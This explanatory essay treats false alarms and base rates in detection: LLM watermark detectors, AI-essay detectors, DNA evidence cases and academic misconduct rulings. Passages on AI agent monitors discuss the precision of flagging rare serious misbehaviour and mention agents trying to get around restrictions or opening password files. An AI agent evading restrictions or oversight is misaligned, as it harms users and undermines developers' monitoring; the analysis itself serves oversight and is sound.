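The number of comparisons grows much faster if a watermark is meant to show which customer generated a text. In one common design, every customer has a separate key. The detector scores the text under every key and treats it as marked if the highest score passes a threshold. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, a company with 100 million customers would need a false alarm rate of one in ten billion for each key.

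Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate of such a detector when it uses Aaronson's score:

false alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−T(0.632τ − 1)))^K

Here K is the number of identities, T is the number of tokens and τ is the threshold for the average score per token. The formula has the same form as the one for n comparisons, and its exponential term is the bound for a single identity. At a fixed threshold above about 1.58, the bound rises with the number of identities and falls as texts get longer. With 1,000 identities and a threshold of 1.7, the bound is 44% for 100 tokens and 0.03% for 200.

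These numbers greatly overstate the actual risk. For 100 tokens, the exact formula for Aaronson's score gives a false alarm rate of about 2 in a million across all 1,000 identities, if its assumptions hold. The bound shows the direction of the effect, but a developer should use the exact formula to choose a threshold.

Fu and Russell also measured false alarms, using 500 texts to choose thresholds and another 500 to test them. The false alarm rate rose from 17.8% with 20 identities to 29.5% with 2,000. Both rates are high because the researchers did not choose thresholds that held the false alarm rate to a low target. They also chose new thresholds for each number of identities, which hid much of the effect. At a fixed rate of 1% per identity, the overall rate would rise from 18% to almost 100% as the number of identities grew. In a separate test, longer texts produced slightly more false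 alarms, contrary to what the bound suggests for a fixed threshold. Changes in the thresholds may explain this too.

Their solution puts two marks in the text. Some tokens carry a mark that is the same for every customer, and the rest carry the customer's identity. The detector first looks for the shared mark, which takes one comparison however many customers there are. With 1,000 identities, this reduced the false alarm rate from 23.1% to 10.9%. In a version that divides the vocabulary into groups, the rate fell from 12.0% to 1.8%.

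The drawback is that fewer tokens are left to identify the customer. In the first version, the share of texts in which the detector correctly found a mark but named the wrong customer rose from about 10% to 19%. The named customer is only the best match among 1,000, like a suspect from a database search. The 1992 committee's idea of testing a suspect on new loci would also work here. An investigator could check other texts from the same account, using only that customer's key.

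### Many essays by the same student

Suppose a student hands in 40 essays during a degree, all written without AI. At a false alarm rate of 1% per essay, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% if the errors are independent. The rate for any single essay is still 1%, but the 33% is relevant to a university that wants to know how many honest students will face an accusation at some point.

A detector that judges style may concentrate its errors on certain writers. If 2% of students write in a way that sets off the detector on 30% of their essays, and the other 98% have a false alarm rate of 0.41%, the average false alarm rate is still 1%.

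| Students | At least one false alarm in 40 essays | At least three |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a rate of 1% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 98% of students, with a rate of 0.41% | 15% | 0.06% |
| 2% of students, with a rate of 30% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| All students in the clustered case | 17% | 2.1% |

Clustering halves the share of students who ever get a false alarm, but 2% of students get 12 each on average. It also weakens the protection students get from a rule of acting only after three flags. The share of honest students wrongly accused under that rule would be 0.7% if errors were independent, but it is 2.1% in the clustered case. Almost all of those accused in the clustered case are students whose natural style resembles AI writing.

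The admissions essays described earlier showed only slight clustering for one detector, so this example probably has more clustering than the best current tools produce. A university can measure clustering by running its detector on many older essays by the same students. A Bonferroni correction for 40 essays would lower the average false alarm rate to 0.025% per essay, but a student with an unusual style could still have a much higher rate.

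### Repeated checks and long documents

Running the same detector twice on the same file normally gives the same result, but running a different detector adds another chance of error. If a teacher checks an essay with five detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, and acts if any of them flags it, the overall false alarm rate can be up to 5%, though it is lower if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. The same limit applies when a platform checks five drafts of one essay, although drafts that share most of their text will often get the same result.

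Stopping at the first flag makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the fifth detector flags an essay after four others passed it, a teacher who reports only the fifth result leaves out four in the student's favour. The 1996 committee's advice to finish testing a group of suspects applies here too. The teacher should choose the detectors beforehand, run all of them and report every result.

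A single check of a long document can involve many comparisons. To find one marked paragraph in a text of 10,000 tokens, a detector may score a 256-token window at successive positions. Even without overlap, the text contains 39 full windows, and if each has a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 32%. A detector that moves the window one token at a time scores 9,745 windows. Neighbouring windows share almost all their tokens, so the formula for independent comparisons would overstate the risk, but the risk is still at least as high as for the 39 separate windows.

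A Bonferroni correction for all 9,745 windows would be much stricter than necessary. A better method is to score each document by its highest window score and set the threshold for that score. For a style-based detector, the developer can scan innocent documents of similar length and record the highest score in each. For a watermark, the developer can use decoy keys again, but rank them by their highest window scores.

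### Choosing the threshold after seeing the score

An investigator can also make extra comparisons without running the detector again. Suppose a university flags essays with a p-value of 1% or less, and one essay gets 3%. If the teacher decides that 5% is good enough for a student who already seems suspicious, and would do the same for other such students, the false alarm rate for those students is 5%, even though the official threshold is 1%. The reverse mistake is to describe an essay with a p-value of 0.08% as flagged by a test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the university would have acted on any p-value up to 1%, its false alarm rate is 1%. The report can still give 0.08% as the essay's p-value.

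Lawyers and statisticians call this kind of error the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Kaye and Sensabaugh mention it when discussing DNA mixtures, where an analyst may discard some possible profiles by judgement and then calculate a match probability as if they had never been possible. They note that fixed rules for interpretation give the analyst less freedom to do this.

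The same problem could have arisen in Puckett's case. California required at least seven loci for a database search, so the laboratory added inconclusive readings to its five and a half clear ones. One of the added loci had three possible readings, and each could have led to a different suspect. If an analyst searches with all three and keeps whichever produces a match, the number of comparisons triples. A teacher can similarly choose which paragraphs to test, whether to remove quotations and whether to count a "mixed" label, so the teacher also needs to make these choices before anyone sees the score.

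## Working out how likely a flag is to be right

A teacher may know a detector's exact false alarm rate, including false alarms from clerical mistakes and repeated comparisons, and still misjudge how likely a flag is to be right. That chance also depends on the detection rate and the base rate. Experts and lawyers in DNA cases have ignored the base rate often enough that two versions of the mistake have names.

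### The prosecutor's fallacy and the false positive fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy treats the random match probability as the chance that the defendant is innocent. Thompson and Schumann named it in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). According to Futility Closet's *Justice Confused* (2014), they found an experienced prosecutor who made this error about a blood type that 10% of people have. He correctly reasoned that an innocent defendant would have a 10% chance of matching the culprit's type, but wrongly concluded that a matching defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. If 10,000 men could have committed the crime and nothing else points to the defendant, about 1,000 of them have the blood type, so the chance that he is guilty is about 0.1%.

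The false positive fallacy is the same mistake applied to the laboratory's error rate. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1% of comparisons between different profiles, and police test people almost at random, so that only one in 1,001 has the culprit's profile. Testing 1,001 people would then produce one true match and ten false ones on average, so a reported match would have only a 9% chance of being true. An analyst who commits the fallacy would conclude from the 1% error rate that the chance is 99%.

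A juror can avoid one fallacy and still commit the other, because the first is about who left the sample and the second is about whether the profiles really match. A teacher using a watermark detector could commit either one, by reading a p-value of one in a million as the chance that the student's text is unmarked, or a process error rate of 1 in 1,000 as 99.9% certainty that nobody mixed up the files. The likelihood ratio that includes laboratory error guards against both mistakes, but only if the teacher multiplies it by the prior odds.

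### The case of Troy Brown

In 1994 someone raped a nine-year-old girl in Carlin, Nevada. Prosecutors charged Troy Brown, who lived in the same trailer park. Renee Romero, an analyst at a sheriff's laboratory, testified that his DNA matched semen on the girl's underwear and that the random match probability was 1 in 3 million.

*The Interpretation of DNA Evidence* (Kaye, 2016) reprints the testimony. The prosecutor asked Romero to express her result as a percentage. She said forensic scientists preferred "one in 3 million" but gave him 99.99967%, leaving out a nine. He had her write the figure on a blackboard and subtract it from 100. With the missing nine restored, the result was 0.000033%. He then asked whether this was the likelihood that the semen was not Brown's. Romero again said she preferred the original figure, but when he pressed her she agreed that his version was "not inaccurate".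 In his closing argument, he told the jurors they could be "99.999967 percent sure", and they convicted Brown.

Romero also underestimated how likely a brother was to match. She put the probability at 1 in 6,500 and said that having two brothers would not change it. Twelve years after the trial, the biologist Laurence Mueller pointed out in a letter that her own assumption, a 25% chance of a match at each of five loci, gives 1 in 1,024. Under assumptions he thought more realistic, the chance that at least one brother would match was 1 in 263 with one brother, 1 in 132 with two, and 1 in 66 with four.

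Two lower federal courts disregarded the DNA testimony because of these errors and found the remaining evidence too weak to convict. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010). In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court described the prosecutor's fallacy and added that even a correct probability that the defendant left the sample is the probability of guilt only if there is no innocent explanation for the sample being there. But Mueller had not disputed the match itself, which the court said "remains powerful inculpatory evidence". The court did not decide whether the misleading testimony had made the trial unfair, because Brown had raised that argument too late.

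The fallacy had little effect on the probability if the only alternative to Brown was an unrelated man. Kaye (2009), in *False, but Highly Persuasive*, shows that if the other evidence put the odds of Brown's guilt at 1 to 1, the match raises them to 3 million to 1, which gives the prosecutor's percentage. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, the match still raises them to 3,000 to 1, or about 99.97%.

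The brothers made a much larger difference. A match is only about 263 times more probable if Brown was the source than if a particular brother was. Suppose that, on the other evidence, Brown and each of the two brothers who lived in Carlin were equally likely to be the source. After the match, there would be a 0.75% chance that one of the brothers was the source, more than 20,000 times the figure on the blackboard. The real chance was lower, because there was evidence that both brothers had been sober and gone to bed early. The possibility of laboratory error also made the blackboard figure far too small, although Brown's family arranged a test of a second sample, which also matched him.

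### Dismissing evidence because others could match

Thompson and Schumann named the opposite mistake the defense attorney's fallacy. Futility Closet gives an example in which a match narrows 5 million possible suspects to 2,500. A defense lawyer might argue that the match means little because 2,499 other people would also match. But only 1 in 2,000 people would match, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 2,000. If the other evidence had put the odds of guilt at 1 to 10, the match raises them to 200 to 1. The lawyer's argument works only if nothing else distinguishes the defendant from the other 2,499.

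The lower courts in Brown's case made a related mistake when they disregarded a strong match because an expert had described it badly. A university would make the same mistake if it ignored every flag after learning that the seller had confused the false alarm rate with the chance that a flagged student is innocent, because the seller's confusion doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

### Ten thousand essays

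Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Share of essays written by AI | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

When the share of AI essays falls from 10% to 1%, the number of correct flags falls by 90%, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the essays were already human-written. Precision therefore falls, and it falls further for a detector with more false alarms. Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and falsely flags 5% of human ones. Its precision is 95% if half the essays are AI-written but only 16% if 1% are.

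The flag has raised the probability of AI authorship from 1% to 48%, so it is informative even though a precision of 48% may look no better than a coin toss. If the teacher then finds an invented reference, and such references are ten times as common in AI essays as in human ones, the probability rises to 90%, assuming the invented reference is independent of the flag.

### Ten million agent sessions

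Monitors of AI agents often look for something very rare. Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions, 100 of which involve serious misbehaviour. If its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it will correctly flag 80 sessions and falsely flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be right.

Raising the detection rate would hardly help. If the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions, precision would rise only from 0.8% to 1%. Lowering the false alarm rate has a much larger effect, as the table shows with the detection rate held at 80%.

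| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 44% |
| 8 in a million | 80 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 89% |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more bad sessions, so the monitor would need an even lower false alarm rate to reach the same precision.

Even the monitor with 0.8% precision is useful for finding cases. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen sessions to find a bad one, but only about 126 flagged sessions. They learn less from the absence of a flag, because only one session in 100,000 is bad to begin with. Among unflagged sessions, the rate is about one in 500,000.

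### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

Computer security had the same problem long before there were AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. Only 2 in every 100,000 records therefore come from an intrusion.

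At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this network would have about one false alarm a day. Two-thirds of alarms would be right if the software caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the network would have 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how well such software works.

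He then compared these requirements with published tests. Several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, while the best came close to the rate he required. He warned that the good results might not hold on real networks, partly because one major evaluation had used simulated traffic.

Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if most were false, even if they had time to check them all. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

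His base rate was also an assumption, and he called for measurements to replace it. If the network had 20 intrusions a day instead of two, precision at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be up to 17% instead of 2%. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more harmless records without a matching increase in intrusions. It would also get worse for an AI company if its harmless sessions grew tenfold while the number of bad ones stayed the same.

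### Estimating an unknown base rate

A university rarely knows how many of its students use AI, but it can count the flags. These include both correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector described above flags 990 of 10,000 essays, the estimate is (9.9% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 10%. If it flags 189, the estimate is 1%. The second estimate is much less reliable, because most of the 189 flags could be false alarms. The next table shows how the estimates change if the actual false alarm rate is not 1%.

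| True false alarm rate | Estimated base rate if 990 essays are flagged | Estimated base rate if 189 essays are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 9.0% | below zero |

A negative estimate means that the assumed false alarm rate is too high for these essays or that chance produced unusually few flags. Small groups often give negative estimates. In a class of 30, one flag gives an estimate of 2.6%, and no flags gives a negative one. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the detection rate is close to the false alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

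A simpler calculation needs neither the base rate nor the detection rate:

share of flags that are wrong ≤ false alarm rate / flag rate

If the detector raises 990 flags, at most 1/9.9 of them, or about 10%, are wrong. A teacher who knows only that the detector has a 1% false alarm rate and flagged 9.9% of all essays can therefore conclude that its precision is at least about 90%. With 189 flags, up to 53% could be wrong.

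In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025, none of the 306 older ones, and 97.4% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote. If its false alarm rate is between zero and 1%, AI wrote between 14% and 15% of the recent abstracts, and at most 7% of the flags are wrong. But Pangram caught only 64.4% of human abstracts that Gemini had polished. If researchers used AI this way, they used it on about 23% of the recent abstracts. All these estimates assume that human academic prose has not come to resemble AI writing since 2015.

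The formula is useless for the agent monitor. The company sees 10,080 flags in ten million sessions and has to subtract about 10,000 false alarms to find the 80 correct flags. If its measured false alarm rate is off by 1% of its value, its estimate of the number of false alarms is off by about 100, which is more than the number of correct flags. The actual number of false alarms also varies by about 100 by chance.

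The company can instead have reviewers check a random sample of flags. If they find 8 real cases among 1,000 flags, precision is about 0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. The 10,080 flags then contain about 81 real cases, and dividing by the 80% detection rate gives about 101 bad sessions in all. Reviewers must be very accurate, because wrongly confirming just 1% of the false alarms would more than double the count. This method works less well for essays, because reviewers often can't tell from the text who wrote it.

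### When no estimate is reliable

If the base rate remains unknown, the university can calculate precision for several plausible values, as in the table for 10,000 essays. It can also work backwards from the precision it wants:

base rate / (1 − base rate) = precision / (1 − precision) × false alarm rate / detection rate

With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong if AI wrote more than 1.1% of the essays. For 95% of flags to be right, AI must have written at least 17% of the essays. People who disagree about how many students use AI may still agree on whether their university is above or below these values.

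### Whether a base rate is fair to an individual

A student may object that her classmates' behaviour is no evidence against her. Legal scholars have argued over the same point. Koehler and Shaviro describe a bitter debate of nearly twenty years over using explicit probabilities at trial, including whether juries may rely on base rates.

Philosophers illustrate the objection with a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop. Ninety-nine stole theirs, and one paid but has no receipt. Police arrest one of the 100 and know nothing else about him. He is 99% likely to be a thief, but most philosophers who have considered such cases think a court should not convict him. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* calls a base rate that stands alone a naked statistic. It reports Thomson's (1986) view that evidence has to be appropriately connected to the event in question.

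The objection is a good reason not to accuse a student merely because most of her classmates use AI. It applies less to combining a base rate with a flag, because the flag depends on what she submitted. Using statistics also doesn't automatically make evidence unsuitable. Ross notes that one could assess even an eyewitness by how often similar witnesses are mistaken.

Leaving out the base rate would not protect the student either. A teacher who reads a false alarm rate of 1% as a 99% chance of guilt is in effect assuming a base rate. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written essays, the teacher is assuming that AI wrote 52% of all the essays. Using a realistic base rate instead will often help the student.

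The same flag is still 91% likely to be right in one class and 48% likely in another, which is uncomfortable. Evidence about the student herself, such as her drafts, reduces the influence of the class average. In Brown's case, Kaye criticised the 1 in 66 figure for four brothers because it was based on all four being equally likely suspects. Two of them apparently lived with their parents more than 440 miles away, and Kaye argued that the figure relied on speculation, such as a 13-year-old slipping away to another state.

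Using a separate base rate for students of one nationality or native language would be harder to defend. It would count other people's conduct against those students, and the detector might have a higher false alarm rate for their writing. A university can start from the same low base rate for everyone, such as 1%. With this detector, a flag on any student's work then has a 48% chance of being right, until the teacher finds evidence specific to that student.

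## Deciding what a flag shows and what to do about it

Even a flag that is certainly right can lead to a false accusation, because an accusation usually claims more than the detector tested. This happened with DNA evidence in a California murder case.

In November 2012, a group of men broke into Raveesh Kumra's home and gagged him with tape, which suffocated him. According to The Marshall Project's *Framed for Murder By His Own DNA* (2018), a laboratory found another man's DNA on Kumra's fingernails. A database search matched it to Lukis Anderson, a homeless man of 26, and police charged him with murder. Anderson, who drank heavily and had a poor memory, told his lawyer that maybe he had done it. A police officer told Anderson that he had never seen a DNA match be wrong.

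The hit was correct, since the DNA was Anderson's. But hospital records showed that he had spent the night of the murder in a hospital bed after drinking heavily. The two paramedics who took him there went to Kumra's house about three hours later and probably carried his DNA with them, perhaps on a device that clips onto a patient's finger. Anderson spent almost half a year in jail because of the mistake.

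Before anyone noticed the records, the lead detective had come up with an explanation for the match. Anderson had once been in the same jail as a friend of one of the burglars, and that friend had driven through Anderson's part of San Jose two days before the murder. In the same way, a teacher who trusts a flag can start to find an ordinary essay suspicious.

### From a DNA match to a crime

Forensic scientists guard against this mistake by dividing a case into levels. In *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, Gill, Hicks and colleagues list four: whose DNA it is, whose blood or other material it came from, what activity left it there, and whether anyone committed an offence. They warn that the strength of the evidence at one level does not carry over to a higher one. The random match probability concerns only whose DNA it is.

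A rough calculation shows how much strength a match can lose between levels. According to the Marshall Project, about one person in five has traces of someone else's DNA on their fingernails. Suppose that an attacker leaves DNA there 40% of the time, and that a laboratory finds exactly one other person's profile. Either the attacker left it and there was no earlier trace, or the attacker left nothing and the trace was already there. The odds that it came from the attacker are 0.4 × 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.2, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. A more discriminating DNA test would not raise that probability.

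Gill and colleagues also object to experts who give a court an enormous likelihood ratio and then list innocent ways the DNA could have got there. In one of their examples, airport staff find a package of drugs in a woman's handbag, and she says someone else put it there. Because the bag is hers, her DNA could easily be on the package either way. The court needs to know how much more probable the DNA result is if she handled the package than if she did not, and a list of possible explanations does not include that information.

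### What a correct flag leaves open

The same questions apply to AI detection.

| Question | DNA on a victim's fingernails | Watermark flag on an essay | Monitor's flag on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trace real? | Is it the suspect's DNA? | Does the text carry Claude's mark? | Did the agent do what the monitor reported? |
| How did it get there? | Did the suspect touch the victim? | Did Claude write, translate or edit the text, and at whose request? | Did someone ask for this, perhaps as a test? |
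| Was it an offence? | Did the suspect take part in the murder? | Did the rules forbid this use of Claude? | Did the action break a rule or do harm? |

Anthropic states that a watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may choose too few words for the mark to register. A translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude only tidied or translated it. The mark does not identify the user, so it cannot show whether the student or somebody else gave the text to Claude.

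Suppose a college lets students use Claude to translate their own essays but not to write them. Of 1,000 essays, Claude wrote 20 and translated 30, and the detector catches 80% of both kinds. It flags 16 essays that Claude wrote and 24 that it translated. Even if the detector never flags unmarked text, 60% of the flagged students broke no rule. A flag is equally likely whether Claude wrote or translated the essay (a likelihood ratio of 1), and lowering the false alarm rate from one in a million to one in a billion would not change that.

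Monitors of AI agents raise the same difficulty. Many of the moderate alerts from OpenAI's internal monitor came from staff who were deliberately testing it. A monitor might also correctly report that an agent opened a file of passwords when an engineer had asked the agent to check whether the file was exposed. A reviewer needs to know the agent's instructions and permissions to tell this apart from misbehaviour, and a more accurate monitor would not supply them. An agent that tries to get around a restriction and fails does no damage, but the attempt still gives the developer a good reason to examine the model.

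### Weighing a wrongful action against a missed case

Once a decision maker has worked out how likely the accusation is to be true, the remaining question is whether that is likely enough to act. Let P be the probability that the accusation is true. Acting risks harming an innocent person, with an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a wrongful action. Doing nothing has an expected cost of P × the cost of a missed case. Acting is better when the second amount is larger, which means when

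posterior odds > cost of a wrongful action / cost of a missed case

MIT OpenCourseWare sets out an equivalent formula by the legal scholar John Kaplan. The odds have to be the odds that the accusation itself is true. At the college that allows translation, the odds that Claude wrote a flagged essay are 16 to 24, although the odds that Claude was involved are overwhelming.

In this example, a college forbids all use of AI, so the flag and the accusation concern the same thing. The detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and has a false alarm rate of 1%, and AI wrote 1% of the essays. The odds that AI wrote a flagged essay are therefore 90 to 99, or about 0.91. The table uses invented losses, including a loss of 10 for a missed case, to compare three responses with doing nothing.

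| Response | Cost if the student is innocent | Odds needed | Probability needed | Worth doing at odds of 0.91? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look at the student's drafts | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5% | Yes |
| A temporary block on the student's result, for one week | 5 | 0.5 | 33% | Yes |
| A penalty | 100 | 10 | 91% | No |

The same flag therefore justifies a second look and a short block, but not a penalty. If the block lasted six months and its harm to an innocent student were 50 instead of 5, it would require odds of guilt of 5 to 1, and the flag would no longer justify it. Even at odds of 20 to 1, a teacher should ask for drafts, if possible, before proposing a penalty, because asking takes little effort and the drafts may change the odds.

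Temporarily blocking an agent can make sense even when a flag is very unlikely to be correct. The monitor described earlier produces 80 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms, so the odds that a flag is correct are 1 to 125. Pausing every flagged session is worthwhile if a missed case does more than 125 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. That is plausible if the pause lasts a minute and the agent could delete a customer's database.

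The ratio of ten in the penalty row comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, cite different ratios from Hale (5), Fortescue and Paley (20), and Starkie (99). Under the cost rule, these correspond to probabilities of 83%, 95% and 99%.

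The ratio should arguably depend on the penalty. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, writes the threshold as s/(s + 1), where s is how many times worse a wrongful finding of guilt is than a missed one. He argues that s should grow with the severity of the punishment. In his example, s rises by one for every three years in prison, so a 30-year sentence gives Blackstone's ratio of ten. On this view, a university needs stronger evidence to expel a student than to fail one essay.

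Günther's threshold never falls below 50%, because he thinks undeserved punishment is always worse than a missed case. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept much lower probabilities outside the criminal law. They argue that a school could be justified in quietly choosing someone else if there is a 6% chance that a job applicant sexually harasses students. The two positions are compatible if a quiet rejection is not a punishment. A second look at an essay is not a punishment either. But Schauer and Zeckhauser would demand more evidence for a decision that is public, leaves a stigma, or takes away something the person already has. A misconduct finding that stays on a student's record or takes away their place at university has some of these effects.

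Günther also assumes that correct decisions have no cost, which several critics of this kind of model dispute. Even a second look takes a teacher's time whether or not the student is guilty, so the assumption is slightly wrong there too. If that time accounts for the whole cost of 0.5, finding a real case saves 9.5 instead of 10, and the odds needed rise from 0.05 to 0.053. The correction matters more when an investigation has a higher cost.

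Blackstone's ratio compares how bad two errors are and does not predict how often each will occur. When AI wrote 10% of the 10,000 essays in the earlier example, the odds that a flagged essay was AI-written were exactly 10 to 1. A university that penalised every flagged student there would punish 90 innocent students and miss 100 guilty ones, which is about one missed case for every wrongful penalty rather than ten.

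### When a second check helps

The obvious second look is to run another detector. As with repeated checks of a file, two false alarm rates of 1% combine to 1 in 10,000 only if the errors are independent. In general, the rate at which both detectors raise a false alarm is

first detector's false alarm rate × share of its false alarms that the second detector also flags

The second factor can be far above 1% if both detectors wrongly flag the same writers. If each has a false alarm rate of 30% for the same 2% of students and 0.41% for everyone else, as in the earlier example of clustered errors, both will flag 0.02 × 0.3² + 0.98 × 0.0041² of innocent essays, which is 0.18%, or about one in 550.

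Whether a second flag justifies a penalty can depend on whether the two detectors' false alarms are independent. Suppose the odds that an essay is AI-written are 0.91 to 1 after the first flag, and each detector catches 90% of AI essays, independently of the other. If the false alarms are independent too, a second flag multiplies the odds by 90, to 82 to 1. If they cluster as in the example, the second detector also flags 18% of the first one's false alarms, so its flag multiplies the odds by only 5. That raises them to about 4.5 to 1, well short of the 10 to 1 needed for a penalty.

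Real detectors have made the same errors on this scale. In the 2023 TOEFL test, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If they had made their mistakes independently at their average rate, about three essays would have been flagged by all seven.

Garland's mathematical limit on detectors that see only one text also applies to any combination of them, because a rule such as "flag the essay if both detectors flag it" is itself a detector that sees only that text. Adding more detectors therefore cannot protect a student whose writing closely resembles AI text, unless the combination also misses most AI essays. For this reason, Garland recommends evidence beyond the submitted text, such as drafts, an oral defence or a profile of the student's writing built from earlier work.

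Retesting a contaminated DNA sample fails to catch the error for a similar reason. When German police were looking for the woman whose DNA came from contaminated swabs, another test on the same swab would have found the same profile. In Anderson's case, a second laboratory would have confirmed that the DNA on Kumra's fingernails was his. The hospital records could clear him because they did not depend on the DNA.

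Whether two checks are independent can also depend on the accusation. A watermark detector and a style-based detector should rarely make the same false alarm on an essay written without AI, because the watermark key is unrelated to the student's style. If both flag an essay, that is strong evidence that AI was involved. But both may correctly flag an essay that Claude only translated, so their agreement would be weak evidence that Claude wrote the original.

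### A score of 100% at Adelphi University

Few disciplinary cases about AI detectors have reached a court. Marber (2026), a New York trial judge, decided one of them in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Orion Newby, a first-year student, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a university tutor. His professor reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin's detector. Newby denied it and submitted results from two other detectors, which gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The official who issued the finding also rejected his appeal.

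Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. In her view, a later email from the professor undermined the accusation. The professor wrote that he expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and he advised Newby to tell the office again that he disagreed. She also found that the university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his two detector results, and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the same official.

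Marber's ruling gives no false alarm rate for any of the three detectors and does not decide whether Turnitin's is reliable. According to Newsday, Adelphi called Turnitin's detector "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in its court papers, and said that the professor had also relied on his experience and the essay's content. Marber found only that the university's decision lacked a valid basis, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI.

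Error rates would have helped the university weigh the three results. The University of Melbourne's staff guide, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, cites company tests with a detection rate of 84.2% and a false alarm rate of 0.7%. At those rates, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 120. The ratio might be higher for a score of 100%, since the published rates cover every score above 20%.

The two passes count in the student's favour, but how much depends on how often those tools miss AI text. If the tools made independent errors, the passes would cut the ratio from 120 to about 3 if both were as good as Turnitin's, but only to about 31 if they had the same false alarm rate and missed half of all AI essays. Where AI wrote 1% of essays, a ratio of 3 gives a 3% chance that AI wrote this one, and a ratio of 31 gives 24%. Both are well below the standard in Adelphi's code of conduct, a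 preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. But if AI wrote 10% of essays, a ratio of 31 gives 77%, which would meet that standard. The university therefore could not have settled the matter by counting how many detectors flagged the essay and how many passed it.

### Referrals at Australian Catholic University

A larger dispute, at Australian Catholic University (ACU), never reached a judgment of this kind. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. Emails and documents that reporters obtained indicated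 that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

One nursing student waited six months for her university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. A university that sees withholding results as a harmless precaution will overlook this kind of loss when deciding whether to withhold them.

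Neither the university's statements nor the reported documents include a false alarm rate. It can't be calculated from the share of referrals that were dismissed, because a false alarm rate is a share of innocent essays, and a dismissal may mean only that the evidence was too weak. The numbers are consistent with Turnitin's stated rate. If the disputed total were right and a quarter of the AI referrals were false alarms, there would have been about 1,350 false alarms. A rate of 0.7% would produce that many from about 193,000 human-written papers, which a university with nine campuses might well collect in a year.

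ACU (2025) told its staff in March 2025 that it would pilot turning the detector off. Accusations continued, and lecturers could still refer students using a guide to features that suggest AI writing. Bergin found students still complaining online months later. The guide also has a false alarm rate, but there is no sign that anyone has measured it.

### Keeping a detector as one piece of evidence

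The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector but tells staff that a high score alone is not grounds for an allegation. They must first find other evidence, such as invented references, unusual file metadata, or a clear difference from the student's earlier work.

The arithmetic supports this policy. If AI wrote 1% of essays, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 120 makes AI authorship 55% likely. The invented reference from the earlier example is ten times as common in AI essays, but by itself it makes AI authorship only 9% likely. If the two are independent, together they make it 92% likely, which is just enough for the penalty in the table of responses. Relying on the detector alone would punish many innocent students, but a university that discarded it would lose the stronger of the two pieces of evidence.

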